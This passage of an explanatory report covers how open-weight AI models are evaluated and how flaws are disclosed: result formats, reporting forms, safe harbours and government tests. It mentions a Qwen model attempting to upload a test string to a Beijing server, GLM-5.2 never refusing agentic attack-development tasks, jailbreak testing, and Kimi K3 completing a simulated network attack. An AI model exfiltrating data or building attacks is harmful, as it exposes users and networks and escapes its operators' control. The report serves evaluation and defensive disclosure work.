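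Few published results come with this much detail. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record included a few basic settings needed to repeat the test, chiefly the temperature and the maximum reply length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

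Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had scored a model by the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of the missing settings may be reported elsewhere, because a program that copies a leaderboard won't find a temperature setting that appears only in a paper.

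Most of the data behind these figures came in a shared format, which *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each record states who ran a test, whether they work for the developer, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file holds every prompt and reply. Nobody can alter a record once the database accepts it, and errors lead to a visible correction or retraction.

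The Every Eval Ever database holds around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Other projects have begun to use its format. Developers of Drupal, the website-building software, are adopting it to exchange test results between their AI modules, according to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*.

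This format would suit the testers' report well because it has a field for the inference platform, where they would name provider X. But that field is blank or "unknown" in 98% of the rows that Batzner and colleagues examined, so the database can rarely help with disputes over which provider caused a result.

Hugging Face's Community Evals, which began in February 2026, shows a model's scores on the page where people download it. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the benchmark, task and score as required. The date, source and notes on the set-up are optional. A badge marks results as "verified" if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing program.

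A model's Hugging Face page isn't yet a good place to report refusals. Hugging Face has to approve each benchmark, and the tool that copies results there from Every Eval Ever handles four, all of which test knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. The model's author can also close a submission or hide a score. A tester with an unwelcome finding should therefore put the full record in the Every Eval Ever database first and treat the model page as an optional extra.

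### Finding whoever can fix it

A closed model has one company behind it, which can change the model for everyone overnight. With an open-weight model, the fault may lie with the developer, a volunteer who converted the file or one of twenty providers. The re-runs described earlier narrow this down, and the answer determines who should hear first:

| Where the fault lies | Who can fix it | What the fix doesn't reach |
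|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer, in its next release | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| A converted file | The uploader or the library that hosts it | Downloaded copies, and identical files under other names |
| A provider's endpoint | The provider, for all its customers at once | Other providers with the same fault |
| A local runner | The people who maintain the software | Users who don't update |
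| An application | The company that wrote the system prompt or filter | Other applications built on the same model |

Converted files deserve more attention than they usually get. Hugging Face (2026) notes that the individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now influence much of what typical users can run. Many are volunteers with no security contact and no duty to respond.

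A flaw in the weights is the hardest to deal with. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that works on a released model served by twenty providers. The developer can train the next version to resist the jailbreak, but it can't recall this one. Each provider can add a filter if someone tells them about the jailbreak. People running the model at home are unlikely to hear about it unless the tester goes public. Keeping the jailbreak secret for a few weeks gives providers time to act, but keeping it secret for much longer does little good because the developer can't repair copies already in use.

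For decades, the practice in software security has been that whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately, and the two agree on a date to publish. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that AI needs its own version, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. One demonstration is usually enough to establish a security hole in ordinary software, but a finding about a model has to be statistically valid. Many reports of bias also don't fit security staff's definition of a vulnerability, and the testers' finding about cleaning products probably wouldn't either.

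### Twelve forms for reporting a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 forms for reporting AI flaws, from AI companies, security agencies and public incident databases. One of OpenAI's forms requires four answers, while the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires at least 18. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. The forms also differ in what they cover, so a tester who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to work out which forms apply and enter much the same information in each.

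Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for how the tester accessed it, although developers told the researchers they need the version and the access route to fix a problem. Recipients also need to know whether a flaw is already public when deciding what to handle first. Only two forms include this question, Google's and the one at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws to all the companies affected.

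Longpre and colleagues built a single form, FLARE-AI, to avoid this repetition. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and accepts nothing, because possessing or sending the material can itself be a crime. Everyone else answers six required questions and any optional ones they choose. The software then writes a machine-readable report that the tester can download or send to several organisations at once.

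Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Hugging Face advised on the design. The organisations consulted were mainly North American and European, which is a serious limitation because many leading open-weight models are Chinese. The automatic routing uses the model's name to identify the relevant developer, security teams, coordinators and databases. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through further training or through dependence on another company's API. Those are the cases in which a provider or a converter needs to know about the flaw.

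The tool is also very new. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a demonstration version that sends reports to a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. For now, the four testers should send their report directly to provider X, copy in the router, and use FLARE-AI to produce the version for everyone else.

### Legal protection for testers

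Testers may hesitate to report a flaw if finding it broke a company's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside testers full protection. Terms of service often banned such testing, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. The brief, co-written by Longpre, calls for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith.

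In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. Bugcrowd called the centre "a brilliant idea", though its business is running disclosure programmes for companies. The proposals grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

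FLARE-AI implements the first proposal and a small part of the third. No single centre yet does all of this work, although Carnegie Mellon reports that recent federal initiatives call for a clearinghouse for AI security flaws.

The second proposal has advanced through a private scheme. HackerOne, another company that pays people to find flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) explains that companies that join promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support the tester if someone else does. The scheme is voluntary, so it protects people only when they test the systems of a company that has joined. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer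 told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A study of false refusals or political bias, for example, could fall outside the policy.

People who download weights and test them at home risk less because they have no account to lose, but they still have to obey the model's licence and the criminal law. Someone who tests the same model through a router agrees to the router's terms and perhaps the provider's too. Neither of those companies made the model, so a safe harbour from the developer wouldn't bind them.

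### How government evaluators test open models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes its own tests of leading open-weight models, and its methods are a useful example for volunteers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model themselves on rented servers, using the developer's recommended settings. They warn that hosted versions may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

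The evaluators chose the 8-bit version of the model over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. They reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check the set-up. They also disclose that leaving out a custom prompt from Z.ai lowered the model's maths scores by 5 to 10%.

The results on safeguards depended heavily on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when staff used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack as an agent. Two volunteers who each reported one of these findings could appear to contradict each other, though the first finding concerns requests that state a malicious purpose and the second concerns technical work with no stated purpose.

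#### How far behind is DeepSeek?

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from school testing that scores the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus's odds of solving any given task were about three times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus would have about a 76% chance.

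DeepSeek's own figures show its model matching systems that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

In response to the suspicion that it picked unflattering tests, CAISI says it committed to the whole set before seeing any results, which would rule out choosing tests by their outcome. Keeping tests private also prevents developers from training on the questions. But outsiders can't check whether PortBench is fair, and CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. A second institute with its own private tests would be the best check.

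In CAISI's comparison of safeguards, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI, like Artificial Analysis, tested closed models with their companies' filters switched on and open models with none, so the gap doesn't show that the American models would refuse more often without those filters. An official who wants to require filters would need different evidence from one who wants to change how developers train models.

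#### What the Kimi tests add

The CAISI evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, measured how often the model's replies agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The model echoed about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Reports on political censorship should therefore state the language of the prompts, because a tester who used only English could find little.

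Governments were able to test Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, before its weights were released. The model became available as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American institutes, came out on July 23. That was four days before the deadline, when Moonshot could still have reconsidered the release, which would be irreversible.

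Starting early limited the evaluation, as the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, on which it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so even official scores for the same model can vary between reports.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. This shows that K3 can carry out such an attack on a network with no active defenders, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 2% to 40%.

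### What the rules offer outside testers

Current rules require much more of companies than of outside testers. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 85 is more useful to volunteers because it lets anyone complain to the national authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complaint has to identify a breach, and a high rate of false refusals may not be one. Longpre and colleagues note that FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for the EU's AI Office or other regulators, so a tester would have to write the complaint separately.

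Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that pre-release government review of new models in the United States was voluntary in July 2026, and that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Evaluators may gain more influence through procurement. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to support testing of the AI that federal agencies buy through a shared platform. These arrangements do not require officials to read outside testers' reports, so a clear first paragraph is especially valuable.

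### How much evidence a decision needs

Officials often have to act before a finding is certain. How sure they need to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If B is the good that an action does when the claim is true, and C is the harm it does when the claim is false, acting makes sense when:

probability that the claim is true > C ÷ (C + B)

If a mistaken warning would do 1 unit of harm and a correct one would prevent 19, the warning is worth issuing when it has more than a 5% chance of being correct. A ban that would do 10 units of harm if mistaken and prevent 10 if correct needs more than a 50% chance. Banning an open-weight model after release prevents less harm because people already have copies. If the ban would prevent only 3 units, the threshold rises to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why being unable to recall the weights is a reason to require stronger evidence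 for a ban, even though it also makes a dangerous release more worrying.

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Warn users | One authentic, complete transcript, if the precaution is cheap |
| Open an inquiry | A documented instance or rate, and a reason to think that a company holds records that would explain it |
| Set a procurement rule | Repeated tests of the exact product on offer and its alternatives, under equal conditions and on more than one date |
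| Restrict a model | Independent replication on the weights, a comparison with the models that would remain available, and evidence that the restriction would reduce harm |

The testers' report about provider X justifies a warning and probably an inquiry, since X knows what system prompt and filters it uses. A buyer could also use the report to choose Y's endpoint over X's. But it gives no reason to restrict model M, because the reference deployment behaved much better.

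#### Cohere's call for rules on where models come from

After a Qwen model tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing, Cohere called for government rules on models' origins. On this scale, Cohere's single trace supports a warning to anyone who gives the model a command line and an open internet connection. It also supports an inquiry, in which officials could ask Cohere how many calls it made in total and ask Alibaba for details of its training environments.

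Cohere's results don't support restricting models by country, because Cohere published no equivalent results for other models. A model's country of origin is also hard to define. A rule would have to assign a country to DeepSeek's Llama-based distillations and to the version of R1 that Perplexity, an American company, retrained.

The best argument for such a rule is that testing can't exclude very rare behaviour. A buyer that would need 300,000 clean calls to rule out one kind of upload might reasonably prefer a developer subject to its country's courts. This argument has some merit for a defence ministry, which can be selective. But blocking unnecessary network connections protects against uploads from any model, including a domestic one.

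A ban would also be expensive. Chatham House cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and argues that where a model was built is a poor guide to how to govern it. That goes slightly too far, since CAISI found differences in censorship and in answers to biology questions. But those differences can be measured, so officials can set rules about the behaviour itself. The computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would help either, and told Hall that malicious people elsewhere could still obtain comparable models.

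A milder rule would require sellers to disclose which weights a product uses, who converted them and at what precision, and which company runs them. The evidence for this rule is much stronger and doesn't come from Cohere. Endpoints with the same name have repeatedly given different results, and buyers usually can't find out why. The rule would apply equally to American, Chinese and European models.

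### Should researchers share a reference deployment?

Many of the disputes described so far would have been shorter if both sides could have sent their prompts to the same well-documented copy of the model. CAISI and Artificial Analysis each build such copies for their own tests, but volunteers need one they can use themselves.

An institution can afford the hardware. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, an eight-GPU server costs about $210,000 to run continuously for a year. Running it for only two eight-hour sessions a week would cut that to about $20,000, and testers could queue their prompts for the next session. Running a model that needs 16 GPUs would cost twice as much. Even the full-time eight-GPU server would cost less than the $300,000 in prizes that Gray Swan offered in its autumn contest, though staff to maintain it could easily cost more than the server itself.

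Finding a suitable host is harder. CAISI has the experience, but foreign developers may not trust a US agency to settle disputes about their models. Developers and providers would be judging their own products. Hugging Face already stores the weights and runs the tests behind its "verified" badge, so it has most of what a host needs. However, it depends on good relations with the companies that publish there. A group of universities in several countries would be the most neutral choice but probably the slowest to organise.

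There are several reasonable objections:

- The host might make a mistake, and everyone would then treat a faulty copy as the truth. Two hosts working separately, each reproducing the developer's published scores, would catch most such errors.
- Someone has to decide which version is the reference. CAISI's choice of 8 bits for GLM-5.2 was sensible, but a person studying the 16-bit release could object. The host can publish its reason and offer a second version when a dispute turns on precision.
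- People could use it to get harmful answers without a filter. They can already download the weights, but free access would help those who lack the hardware. The host would need to check who its users are and keep logs.
- Testers would have to show the host their private prompts, and a developer that obtained them could train on them.
- New models arrive every few weeks, so the host could cover only a few.

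A cheaper first step would avoid most of these problems. For each major release, a host could run each prompt in a fixed set a few hundred times and publish every reply, along with the file hash, the settings and a script that rebuilds the set-up. The tests for identifying a model need only stored replies like these, so a volunteer could compare a provider's replies with them for a few dollars. The host would need the live server only for disputes that the stored replies couldn't settle.
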